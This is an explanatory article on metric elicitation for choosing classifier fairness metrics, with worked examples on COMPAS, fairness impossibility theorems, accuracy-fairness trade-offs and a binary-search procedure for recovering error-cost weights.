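# Choosing Fairness Metrics by Metric Elicitation

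## What fairness metrics measure and what metric elicitation tries to recover

Metric elicitation is a way of choosing the metric used to judge a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes such as "will repay" and "will default". Someone who understands the decision compares classifiers two at a time and picks the better one. An algorithm uses those choices to estimate how bad that person finds each kind of error. The fairness version also estimates how much weight the person gives to differences between groups, such as men and women or black and white defendants.

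Such a method is needed because fairness metrics, which measure how differently a classifier treats groups, can conflict. The standard example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that black defendants who did not reoffend had been rated high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company that developed the score, replied that a high-risk rating was equally trustworthy for both groups, because roughly the same share of high-risk defendants in each reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were correct but measured different things.

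### The rates and the criteria

A confusion matrix is a two-by-two table that counts a yes-or-no classifier's true positives (people it correctly places in the positive class), false positives (people it wrongly places there), true negatives (people it correctly leaves out) and false negatives (people it wrongly leaves out). "Positive" refers to the outcome the classifier is meant to detect, whether or not that outcome is good. In lending it usually means that the person will repay, in medicine that the patient has the disease, and in the COMPAS data that the defendant reoffends.

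Raw counts are hard to compare between groups of different make-up, so fairness metrics use rates:

- The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive. It describes the group, and no classifier can change it.
- The true positive rate is the share of truly positive people whom the classifier picks out. The rest of them make up the false negative rate.
- The false positive rate is the share of truly negative people whom the classifier picks out by mistake.
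- The selection rate is the share of the whole group that the classifier picks out, rightly or wrongly.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of those picked out who are truly positive.

Consider one classifier and two groups of 100 people each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 50 | 20 |
| True positives | 40 | 16 |
| False negatives | 10 | 4 |
| False positives | 10 | 16 |
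| True negatives | 40 | 64 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Precision | 80% | 50% |

The classifier in the example fails demographic parity (also called statistical parity), which requires equal selection rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group B), where Ŷ is the prediction. Its rates are 50% and 32%. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to demographic parity because it ignores the true labels. When base rates differ, even a perfect classifier fails. In the example, it would select 50 people from group A and 20 from group B. A lender could pass, however, by accepting qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages match. Chouldechova thinks demographic parity suits hiring and admissions, where law or policy may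 call for equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

Hardt and colleagues instead proposed equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, or P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, group B) for both values of the true label Y. The example satisfies both conditions, and a perfect classifier always does. Chouldechova calls the same requirement error rate balance. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. For example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. ProPublica criticized COMPAS for having unequal error rates.

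Northpointe's defence rested on predictive parity, which requires equal precision across groups, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, group A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, group B). Equalized odds conditions on the true outcome and measures how people are classified, whereas predictive parity conditions on the classifier's prediction and measures how often it is correct. In the example, precision is 80% in group A and 50% in group B, so the classifier clearly fails predictive parity.

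So the same classifier is fair by equalized odds but unfair by demographic parity and predictive parity. How much these failures matter depends on what people are selected for. If they are selected for a loan, people in group B can object that they receive 32 loans to group A's 50. If they are selected for a stricter sentence, the stronger complaint is that half of those selected in group B should not have been, compared with one in five in group A. Chouldechova proves that when base rates differ, no classifier can satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds unless it predicts perfectly.

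All three criteria compare groups. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues set out in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), requires the classifier to treat any two people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task. The same paper gives cases in which statistical parity holds but the outcome for an individual is still "blatantly unfair". To apply individual fairness, someone has to supply a measure of who is similar to whom.

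People often choose different fairness metrics for different features when they have the choice. In the study *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants matched fairness metrics to the data features they had selected, producing 128 pairings. Only six participants used the same metric, or the same combination of metrics, throughout.

### An oracle with an unknown metric

*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) treats choosing a metric as a problem of recovering one the decision-maker already has, rather than arguing about which criterion is correct. It assumes that this metric is a function φ that gives every classifier a number, and that the decision-maker cannot write it down. The paper calls the decision-maker the oracle, a computer science term for a source that answers questions without revealing how it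 works. The oracle can be a single expert, a panel or a whole population of users.

The running example is a doctor who relies on a classifier to diagnose cancer. A false positive exposes a healthy patient to the side effects of treatment, while a false negative leaves a sick patient untreated and at risk of death. A doctor who works with such cases has some sense of how many false positives would be as bad as one false negative but has never put a number on it, and metric elicitation is meant to recover that number.

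The oracle only has to answer pairwise queries. Each query presents two classifiers, h₁ and h₂, or just their error rates, and the oracle says which is better. Formally, the answer is 1 if φ(h₁) > φ(h₂) and 0 otherwise. The task is to find an estimate φ̂ within a small distance of φ using as few queries as possible, because human answers are expensive to collect. Showing only the rates loses no relevant information so long as φ depends only on them. The rates must be feasible, meaning that some real classifier could achieve them, because a researcher would learn nothing useful about trade-offs by asking about, for example, a diagnostic test that makes no errors.

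With two classes and no groups, the base rate fixes how many people are truly positive, so the number of true positives determines the number of false negatives. True negatives determine false positives in the same way. If the doctor's metric is linear, it therefore needs only two weights, φ = a₀·TN + a₁·TP. Doubling both weights doesn't change the doctor's preferences, so the only unknown is their ratio.

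Fairness adds terms. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, define a cost, so that lower is better, which for two classes and two groups reads:

Ψ = (1 − λ)·(a₁·FPR + a₂·FNR) + λ·(b₁·|FPR_A − FPR_B| + b₂·|FNR_A − FNR_B|)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, computed over everyone in the first bracket and by group in the second. The error weights a measure how bad the oracle finds each kind of misclassification. The gap weights b (B for the whole set when there are more than two groups) measure how bad the oracle finds a difference between groups in each error rate. The trade-off weight λ runs from 0, where only errors count, to 1, where only gaps count. All of these weights are unknown at the start.

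The two-group example shows how an answer can carry information about them. Suppose a developer makes the classifier stricter for group B, so that it selects 15 people there (12 true positives and 3 false positives) instead of 32. Group A's results stay the same. Precision is now 80% in both groups, and total errors fall from 40 to 31. But the true positive rate in group B drops to 60%, and the gap in selection rates grows from 18 percentage points to 35. A person is then asked which classifier is better.

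Suppose an oracle weighs the two kinds of error equally and the two kinds of gap equally. The original classifier has error rates of 20% and no gaps, so its loss, ignoring a shared constant, is (1 − λ) × 0.40. The stricter classifier has an overall false positive rate of 10% (13 of 130) and a false negative rate of 25.7% (18 of 70), with gaps of 16.25 and 20 points. Its loss is (1 − λ) × 0.357 + λ × 0.3625. The two losses are equal when the trade-off weight λ is about 0.11, so an oracle who prefers the original classifier has a λ above that value, and one who prefers the stricter classifier has a λ below it. Further questions narrow the range, and most of the technical work in this literature is on choosing questions so that few are needed.

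### Why ask for comparisons

Hiranandani and colleagues don't ask the doctor outright how many false alarms are worth one missed cancer, though that would be quicker. Their reason, given in both the 2018 and 2020 papers, is that people are often inaccurate when they have to state preferences in absolute terms. The whole design depends on this claim, but the 2020 paper supports it with only one citation, a 2013 machine-learning study about learning from relative queries.

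*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence. Ten people tried the procedure on a cancer-diagnosis task and were interviewed afterwards. All ten could say which error was worse, but none could put a number on it, such as "10x worse", with full confidence. They agreed that comparing two confusion matrices on the screen was easier than quantifying how bad each error was. The sample is very small, and people do not necessarily answer a question more accurately because it feels easier. Still, the finding fits the predicament of the doctor, who knows which error is worse but not by how much, fairly well.

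Weights are harder to state for fairness metrics, because there are more of them and less agreement on what they should apply to. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) describes a practitioner who wants to weight the gap between each pair of groups differently but can't supply the exact weights or a formula. Three groups form three pairs and five groups form ten, and each pair has its own weight for every kind of error.

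The oracle has to answer many comparisons because each answer is only a yes or no, whereas a stated ratio would give the relative weights directly. Comparisons can also determine only the proportions of the weights, not their absolute size. This doesn't matter for ranking or training classifiers, since multiplying a metric by a positive constant doesn't change any ranking.

### What "implicit preference" assumes

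Hiranandani and colleagues call the preferences they want to recover "implicit" and "innate". These words describe a person who already has a metric but has not expressed it. That description rests on three assumptions, which are easiest to see in the general problem statement in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021), a doctoral thesis that brings the early papers together.

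In that statement the oracle "has access to the underlying metric" and answers by comparing the metric's value on the two classifiers, so the metric exists before the first question. If people instead form a view while looking at the screen, and a different chart or opening question would have led them to a different view, the procedure still returns a set of weights, but there was no earlier metric for those weights to match. The mathematical guarantees assume that the metric already exists, so they cannot be used to check whether it does.

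The preference must also stay the same throughout the interview. Hiranandani allows the oracle to answer wrongly only when the two classifiers score within a small margin of each other on the oracle's own metric. The guarantees therefore do not cover a person who gets an easy question wrong because they tire, misread a chart or change their mind halfway through. The 2020 fairness paper proposes that a metric learned on one dataset can be used for another, provided the expert believes that the context and the trade-offs are the same. This requires the preference to stay stable after the interview as well.

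The assumption about form is the easiest of the three to miss. The researcher chooses the form of φ before asking any questions, and the answers determine only its coefficients. In the two-group example, both gaps in error rates are zero, so the fairness part of Ψ is zero whatever the values of b and λ. Someone might object that the classifier selects 50% of one group and 32% of the other, or that its precision is 80% in one and 50% in the other, but no setting of the weights can express either objection. The procedure would still return the weights that best suited its own sequence of questions, without reporting a failure. With two groups, the absolute value signs also penalize a gap equally whichever group is worse off, although many people who care about discrimination care about its direction.

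These limits come from the particular formula. The thesis states the general framework for any list of measurements of a classifier, so a designer could include selection rates or precision, though the existing algorithms might then need changing. But the designer has to choose the list before querying the oracle, and so makes part of the choice among fairness criteria without the oracle's feedback. Any metric built on group rates has other limits. The 2020 paper acknowledges that its approach can miss unfairness between individuals and has difficulty where groups overlap, change or are unknown.

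### How the framework developed

Metric elicitation started from work in economics and psychology that infers what people want from what they buy at posted prices. Classifiers have no prices, so the 2018 paper, which appeared at a conference in 2019, took its trade-offs from the set of confusion matrices that real classifiers can achieve. It covered two-class problems and assumed that the metric is either a weighted sum of the four cells of the confusion matrix or a ratio of such sums. The ratios include common measures such as the F-measure, which combines precision and the true positive rate. Much of the later research relaxes this assumption about the metric's form.

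A second paper in 2019 extended the method to any number of classes. The number of possible errors grows quickly with the number of classes, because there are k² − k ways to mistake one of k classes for another, or twenty for five classes. The 2020 fairness paper added groups and reported no known earlier method for eliciting group-fairness metrics. Its experiments used simulated oracles, computer programs that answer according to a randomly generated metric, with two to five classes and two to five groups. A simulated oracle satisfies all three assumptions by construction, so these experiments can show that the algorithm finds the weights when they exist, but not whether people have such weights.

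The quadratic paper, first posted in 2020 and published in 2022, replaced linear penalties with quadratic ones. A quadratic penalty is four times as large for a gap of 20 points as for a gap of 10, while a linear penalty is twice as large. This suits someone who can tolerate small differences between groups but finds large ones unacceptable. The same approach extends to higher-order polynomials, which can approximate a very wide range of preferences but require more questions. The method still measures unfairness through differences in the groups' predictive rates, so the classifier in the two-group example would again receive no fairness penalty. The paper's tests also used simulated oracles.

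Ali and colleagues were the first to test metric elicitation with people, in a study they describe as the first implementation of the framework. The study used the two-class method from 2018 and a breast cancer dataset, with no groups, so it tested whether the procedure could recover how people weigh different errors against each other, but not whether it could recover fairness weights.

*Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) extends metric elicitation to attributes that a confusion matrix doesn't record, such as money and speed. A hospital may accept a slightly less accurate model that is cheaper, or a faster one if delays are dangerous. The method adds each such attribute to the metric as a term with its own weight. On synthetic data, it recovered weights that matched the true ones to two decimal places, after 120 queries in the runs with two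 classes and two extra attributes. A program answered those queries, and a busy doctor may not be willing to answer that many.

In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) also applies the idea to individual fairness, asking panels which people count as similar and how much their scores may differ. Shah then calculates how much a classifier's scores must change when a new community holds a different standard.

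## Why the fairness criteria conflict and what has to be traded

In a group with a given base rate, any two of a classifier's precision, true positive rate and false positive rate determine the third. Chouldechova traces the conflict between predictive parity and equalized odds to this fact.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN truly positive people, and the classifier finds TPR × pN of them. Its precision, PPV, tells us how many false positives come with each true positive, namely (1 − PPV)/PPV. At 80% precision, for instance, there is one false positive for every four true positives. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N truly negative people gives the false positive rate:

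FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × TPR

The factor p/(1−p) is the odds that a member of the group is truly positive, and it depends only on the base rate. So if two groups have different base rates but the same precision and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates have to differ.

In the two-group example, the odds of a positive are 1 in group A (50 positive, 50 negative) and 0.25 in group B (20 positive, 80 negative). Suppose a classifier has a precision and a true positive rate of 80% in both groups. Its false positive rate is then 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% in group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% in group B. Raising group B's false positive rate to 20% to match group A's gives the original classifier from the example, with 16 false positives in group B instead of 4 and a precision of 50%. Keeping group B's precision at 80% and raising its true positive rate instead is impossible,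 since that rate would have to reach 320%.

### What the theorems rule out

Chouldechova's result is that if a yes-or-no classifier has equal precision across groups with different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across those groups. The exception is a classifier cautious enough to make no false positives that also misses the same share of actual positives in each group. Its precision is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group, so it satisfies both criteria without being perfect. This exception is slightly wider than perfect prediction, the one people usually name, but few real classifiers come close to it.

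Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group who receive a score of 0.3, 30% are truly positive, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: truly positive people receive the same average score in both groups.
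- Balance for the negative class: truly negative people receive the same average score in both groups.

A scoring method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction. In the two-group example, balance requires truly negative people to have the same average score, x, in both groups, and truly positive people to have the same average score, y. Calibration implies that the scores in each group add up to the number of truly positive people in it, so 50x + 50y = 50 in group A and 80x + 20y = 20 in group B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same, and giving everyone the base rate as their score would satisfy them. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to a judge's estimates as much as to a program's.

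Demographic parity conflicts with the other criteria too. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when base rates differ, a score that satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds carries no information about the outcome. It also shows that no score can satisfy demographic parity and have each value correspond to the same outcome rate in both groups. Predictive parity, as defined here, is a weaker requirement because it covers only the people selected, so it can hold alongside demographic parity. For example, a classifier that selects 20 people from each group, 16 of them correctly, has equal selection rates and equal precision. But it finds only 32% of the truly positive people in group A, against 80% in group B.

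### The COMPAS dispute

The two sides in the 2016 dispute drew their figures from essentially the same table. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives two-year results for 7,214 defendants. It counts a new arrest as reoffending and any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
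| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Precision, which Northpointe relied on, was similar for the two groups and slightly higher for black defendants, while the error rates ProPublica relied on differed widely. Both sides' figures use the same 805 black and 349 white defendants whom the score wrongly flagged. They make up 45% of the black defendants and 23% of the white defendants who did not reoffend, but 37% of the black defendants and 41% of the white defendants who were flagged. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica argued that the company's figures describe how well the test serves its customers, mainly judges, and that things look very different to defendants wrongly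 classified as future criminals.

The odds of reoffending were 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. By the identity, if precision and true positive rates were equal across the two groups, black defendants would unavoidably have a false positive rate 1.63 times as high as white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91, mainly because the score flagged a larger share of black reoffenders (72% against 52%). Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cutoff for "higher risk" too low, but Chouldechova found large gaps at a stricter cutoff as well.

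*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that an error in constructing the dataset raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, but it does affect precision, so the figures of 63% and 59% are probably too high. Even with corrected figures, a court would still have to decide which row of the table to care about.

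### Errors, gaps and accuracy

The COMPAS argument was mostly about which gap between groups matters. Anyone choosing a metric also has to decide, as separate questions, how bad each kind of error is and how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

Even if nobody cares about groups, the choice of classifier depends on how bad a false negative is relative to a false positive. In the two-group example, the original classifier makes 26 false positives and 14 false negatives, while the stricter one makes 13 false positives and 18 false negatives. If a false negative is more than 3.25 times as bad as a false positive, the original is better, and otherwise the stricter one is. For reoffending, Chouldechova cites estimates of this ratio that run from 2.6 to more than 15, so experts who accept different estimates could disagree about which classifier is better.

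Chouldechova shows when a particular gap matters by using a hypothetical sentencing policy that gives the maximum penalty to everyone rated high-risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who will not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is then the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. If that difference were twelve months, ProPublica's rates would mean about two and a half extra months, on average, for black defendants who would not have reoffended. Some agencies, though, use risk scores to decide who gets help. In that case, the people who lose out are those wrongly rated low-risk, so the natural concern is the gap in false negative rates.

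Closing a gap between groups can reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) studied lending decisions based on FICO credit scores. The most accurate rule was right 88.2% of the time, with a precision of 91% for white applicants and 79% for black applicants. Their algorithm brought precision to 91% for both groups and lowered accuracy to 86.8%.

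The new rule had other drawbacks besides lower accuracy. Benger and Ligett also required that rejected applicants in both groups be equally likely to have repaid if given a loan. Under the original rule, 20% of rejected white applicants and 13% of rejected black applicants would have repaid; under the new rule, 23% of both would have. The new rule also has to treat white applicants partly at random, so two with the same score could receive different answers. A lender might reasonably object to that more than to losing 1.4 percentage points of accuracy.

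### The Pareto frontier

A classifier is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The results of these classifiers make up the Pareto frontier. Any other classifier can be discarded without settling disagreements about values, because some alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

Suppose the objectives are few total errors and a small gap in true positive rates. The original classifier makes 40 errors with no gap, and the stricter one makes 31 errors with a gap of 20 points, so neither is better on both objectives. A classifier with 42 errors and a gap of 5 points would be worse than the original on both, so nobody who cares only about these two objectives should choose it.

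Now suppose better data made it possible to reach 80% precision and an 80% true positive rate in both groups. That classifier would make 28 errors with no gap in true positive rates, and would beat both of the others. But it would have a 15-point gap in false positive rates, where the original has none. If people care about that gap, the new classifier does not beat the original, so the frontier can't be drawn until someone chooses which gap to measure.

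Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, show that the frontier for yes-or-no decisions depends only on the population, the value of the outcomes to those involved and the chosen measure of fairness. The technique used to build the classifier affects only how close a developer gets to the frontier. Rules on the frontier apply a separate cutoff for each group to people's probability of success. For some fairness measures, the best rule picks people below a cutoff and passes over those most likely to succeed. The analysis allows every possible rule, including ones that use group membership, so fewer options remain where the law forbids separate cutoffs.

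Matsui Smola and Smola quantify one part of the trade by adding the gap in selection rates to the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. For a yes-or-no decision, this sum must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR, which measures how informative the classifier is. In the two-group example, the base rates differ by 30 points and TPR − FPR is 60 points, so the sum must be at least 18 points. The original classifier is already at this minimum, with a gap of 18 points in selection rates and none in error rates. If the base rates differed by only 10 points, the minimum would be 6 points.

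Calculations of this kind can't determine which point on the frontier to choose. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) describes moving along a frontier by varying a number between 0 and 1 that represents the designer's preference. The trade-off weight λ plays much the same role in metric elicitation, and both numbers have to come from a person.

### When the trade-off in rates is not the trade-off in people's lives

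Error rates matter because of how decisions affect people, and a frontier drawn in error rates may misrepresent those effects. Suppose a borrower gains 1 from a loan they repay and loses 1 from a loan they default on. Under the original classifier, which satisfies equalized odds, group A gains 40 − 10 = 30 per hundred people and group B gains 16 − 16 = 0. Under the stricter classifier, which violates equalized odds, group B gains 12 − 3 = 9. With these made-up values, the stricter classifier looks fairer by its effects despite its error rates, because the worse-off group does better and the gap between the groups shrinks.

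In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) examine this problem with the German Credit dataset, a standard collection of loan records. They first found the lending rules with the best trade-offs between accuracy and equal opportunity. They then scored these rules by the lender's expected profit and by how the benefits to borrowers were spread across groups, and compared them with rules chosen directly on those two measures. The rules chosen for accuracy and equal opportunity covered only a small part of the possible outcomes and were often worse than the alternatives.

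How much utility the lender lost also depended heavily on how fairness was defined. If the aim was to make the worse-off group as well off as possible, the lender could keep about 98% of its maximum utility by using separate cutoffs for each group. If the aim was to remove all difference in benefit between groups, the lender kept less than 75%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that stakeholders should see the available trade-offs before they choose a fairness constraint.

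The values for borrowers and lenders were chosen as illustrations, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a real bank would lose. The mismatch doesn't depend on those exact figures. It matters for metric elicitation because a person who sees only error rates has to work out what they mean for borrowers.

### Is approximate fairness good enough?

Most impossibility results concern exact equality, which few people demand in practice. Bell, Bynum and colleagues argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that the conflict largely disappears once small differences are acceptable. They counted the combinations of rates that keep the gaps between groups in false positive rate, false negative rate and precision within a given margin. With a margin of 5 percentage points, many combinations were possible when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

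They then tested the idea on five real datasets, covering exam results, loans, diabetes, and American census data on work and income. In 29 of 32 pairings of a prediction task with an attribute such as sex or race, they could select a set of people for whom all three rates were roughly equal across groups (a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2), with no loss of precision.

This is good evidence that the theorems rule out less than people often assume, but it has a large gap because Bell and colleagues made their selections using the true outcomes, which a real classifier does not have. They proved that suitable selections exist, but say that finding a model that makes them is an open problem. Hsu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) make some progress on this problem in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*. Their method adjusts an existing model's predictions to come as close as possible to satisfying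 demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together. In their experiments, it improved fairness on the different criteria with little loss of performance.

The result also weakens as base rates move apart. In the diabetes data, where 90% of women and 45% of men had the disease, Bell and colleagues found suitable selections only when selecting 5–10% of people. Dividing people into finer groups tends to weaken the result further. In the income data, grouping people by race and sex together, rather than by race alone, raised the largest difference in base rates from 20 to 30 percentage points and lowered the largest share of people one could select fairly from 50% to 35%.

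This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues, who also prove an approximate version of their theorem, in which a score that nearly meets their three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem doesn't quantify "nearly", and a tolerance of 5 points still allows a fair amount of difference in base rates and error in prediction.

COMPAS shows what allowing small gaps between groups can involve. If the results for white defendants stayed the same, and black defendants had a precision of 64%, a true positive rate of 47.5% and a false positive rate of 28.3%, all three gaps would be under 5 points. These figures satisfy the identity, though there may be no cutoff on the actual score that produces them. About 297 fewer black defendants who did not reoffend would be flagged, but the score would also miss about 466 more who did. Someone who thinks a missed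 reoffender is several times as bad as a false alarm would consider this a serious harm, while someone mainly concerned about people wrongly flagged might gladly accept it.

Approximate fairness weakens the claim that one must give up a criterion altogether, especially where base rates are close, but someone still has to decide whether the margin should be 2 points or 10. Bell and colleagues think that decision should come in advance and in consultation with those affected. If many classifiers fall within the margin, someone also has to choose among them, and they may differ a good deal in the errors they make.

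### What elicitation can settle

Metric elicitation can supply the preference needed to choose a point on the frontier. Because the person compares only classifiers that could exist, choosing between two points on the frontier always means accepting a loss on one objective for a gain on another. The resulting weights can then identify one classifier, and they record how much of each objective the person was willing to give up.

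The criteria still conflict. If the metric gives more weight to equal error rates, positive predictions will generally be less reliable for the group with the lower base rate. If it gives more weight to equal precision, the group with the higher base rate will generally face more false positives or more missed positives. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the data for two groups differ at all, satisfying any finite list of criteria still leaves some other criterion violated. An elicited metric can justify a compromise to the person whose preferences it records, but it gives the people disadvantaged by that compromise no reason to accept it unless they have reason to accept that person's judgment.

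## Finding the relative cost of errors by binary search

The simplest form of metric elicitation searches for one number that measures how bad a missed positive is compared with a false alarm. It ignores groups, but the methods for finding fairness weights reuse the same binary search.

Because only the ratio of the doctor's two weights matters, Ali and colleagues make them add up to 1, which leaves a single unknown, a₀:

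φ = a₀·TN + (1 − a₀)·TP

TN and TP are shares of all patients, so if 10% of patients have cancer, a perfect classifier has a TN of 0.9 and a TP of 0.1. A false alarm removes one patient from the true negatives and has weight a₀. A missed cancer removes one from the true positives and has weight 1 − a₀. If a₀ is 0.5, the two errors are equally bad and the metric ranks classifiers by ordinary accuracy. A doctor who fears missed cancers more than false alarms has an a₀ below 0.5.

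### Each metric has its own threshold

Many classifiers estimate the probability that a case is positive and then predict "positive" if the estimate reaches a threshold. The best threshold is a simple function of a₀.

If a patient has cancer with probability s, predicting cancer earns 1 − a₀ when it is right, or (1 − a₀)s on average. Predicting no cancer earns a₀(1 − s) on average. The first amount is at least as large as the second exactly when s ≥ a₀, so the best classifier predicts cancer whenever the probability is at least a₀. For a doctor with an a₀ of 0.2, predicting cancer for a patient with a 30% risk earns 0.24 and predicting no cancer earns 0.14. At a 10% risk the figures are 0.08 and 0.18, so the doctor should prefer to predict no cancer.

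Hiranandani and colleagues (2018) prove that no classifier, however complicated, does better on the metric than this one. Conversely, someone whose favourite threshold is 0.2 must have an a₀ of 0.2, so a program can find the metric by finding the favourite threshold. The doctor only has to think about the numbers of errors that different thresholds produce.

### Why preference has a single peak

Trying every threshold would take too many questions. The search can skip most thresholds because a doctor with a linear metric has a preference that rises as the threshold increases to a₀ and falls after that.

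Raising the threshold slightly from t changes the prediction only for patients whose probability of cancer is about t. A fraction 1 − t of them are healthy, and the classifier now correctly clears them, which gains a₀ each. The remaining fraction, t, have cancer, and the classifier now misses them, which loses 1 − a₀ each. The average change per patient is a₀(1 − t) − (1 − a₀)t, which simplifies to a₀ − t. This is positive when t is below a₀ and negative when t is above it, so the peak is at a₀. If a doctor prefers a threshold of 0.25 to one of 0.5, the peak cannot lie above 0.5, so the program can drop the upper half of the range after one answer.

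This argument works only if there are patients at every level of risk. If no patient has a probability between 0.3 and 0.4, all the thresholds in that range give the same classifier and the curve has a flat stretch. The 2018 paper assumes there are no such gaps.

The probability estimates must also be accurate. Suppose a model understates risk, so that 30% of the patients it scores at 0.2 actually have cancer. A doctor with an a₀ of 0.3 would prefer this model with its threshold at 0.2, so the program would report an a₀ of 0.2. That value implies that the doctor considers a missed cancer four times as bad as a false alarm, when the true figure is about 2.3. The doctor's choice is correct, because the error counts on the screen came from real patients. The mistake is reading the model's threshold as the doctor's weight. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that small errors in the probability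 estimates lead to only small errors in the confusion matrix of the best classifier, but this gives more assurance about the choice of classifier than about the ratio.

### The search, step by step

The procedure that Ali and colleagues set out starts with the whole range of thresholds, from 0 to 1. In each round, the program takes the two ends of the current interval and three evenly spaced points between them. It asks the person to compare each of these five classifiers with its neighbour, which makes four queries. Then it halves the interval:

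- If one of the two lowest thresholds wins, it keeps the lower half.
- If the middle threshold wins, it keeps the middle half.
- If one of the two highest wins, it keeps the upper half.

The rounds continue until the interval is no wider than a tolerance ε, and the program reports the midpoint.

To see it work, suppose the doctor's a₀ is 0.2 and the estimated probabilities are accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that half of all patients have cancer. A classifier with threshold t then misses a share t²/2 of all patients and raises false alarms for (1 − t)²/2. These are the five classifiers in the first round:

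| Threshold | Missed cancers per 100 patients | False alarms per 100 patients | Score φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.400 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 28.1 | 0.419 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.75 | 28.1 | 3.1 | 0.269 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 0.100 |

The doctor sees the error counts but not the scores. In the first query, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.25 misses 3 cancers but avoids 22 false alarms, and the doctor accepts the trade. Raising it to 0.5 would miss another 9 cancers and avoid another 16 false alarms, which the doctor rejects. The doctor also prefers the lower threshold in the two remaining queries, so the program keeps the interval from 0 to 0.5.

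With evenly spread probabilities, the score works out to φ = 0.42 − (t − 0.2)²/2. The doctor therefore always prefers whichever threshold is nearer 0.2, and the rest of the run is easy to follow:

| Round | Thresholds on offer | Winner | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 to 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.125, 0.1875, 0.25, 0.3125, 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.125 to 0.25 |
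| 4 | 0.125, 0.156, 0.1875, 0.219, 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.156 to 0.219 |
| 5 | 0.156, 0.172, 0.1875, 0.203, 0.219 | 0.203 | 0.1875 to 0.219 |

At a tolerance of 0.05, which Ali and colleagues used, the program stops here after 20 questions and returns an a₀ of 0.203.

A missed cancer costs 1 − a₀ and a false alarm costs a₀, so the estimated ratio is 0.797/0.203, or about 3.9, compared with a true ratio of 4. The final interval gives ratios from 3.6 to 4.3, and reporting that range would be more honest than reporting the midpoint alone.

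Each extra round of four questions doubles the precision, so tightening the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the total from 20 questions to 40. The number of questions grows in proportion to the logarithm of 1/ε, written O(log 1/ε). Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate of growth. For example, a tolerance of 0.05 divides the range into 20 slots, and four yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 16 possibilities, so any method needs at least five questions.

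If the answers are consistent, ten questions would be enough instead of twenty, because the two comparisons that involve the middle threshold determine which half to keep. A program could manage with five, one per round, by comparing two thresholds just on either side of the midpoint. But the classifiers at those thresholds would make nearly the same errors, and a person could hardly tell which was better.

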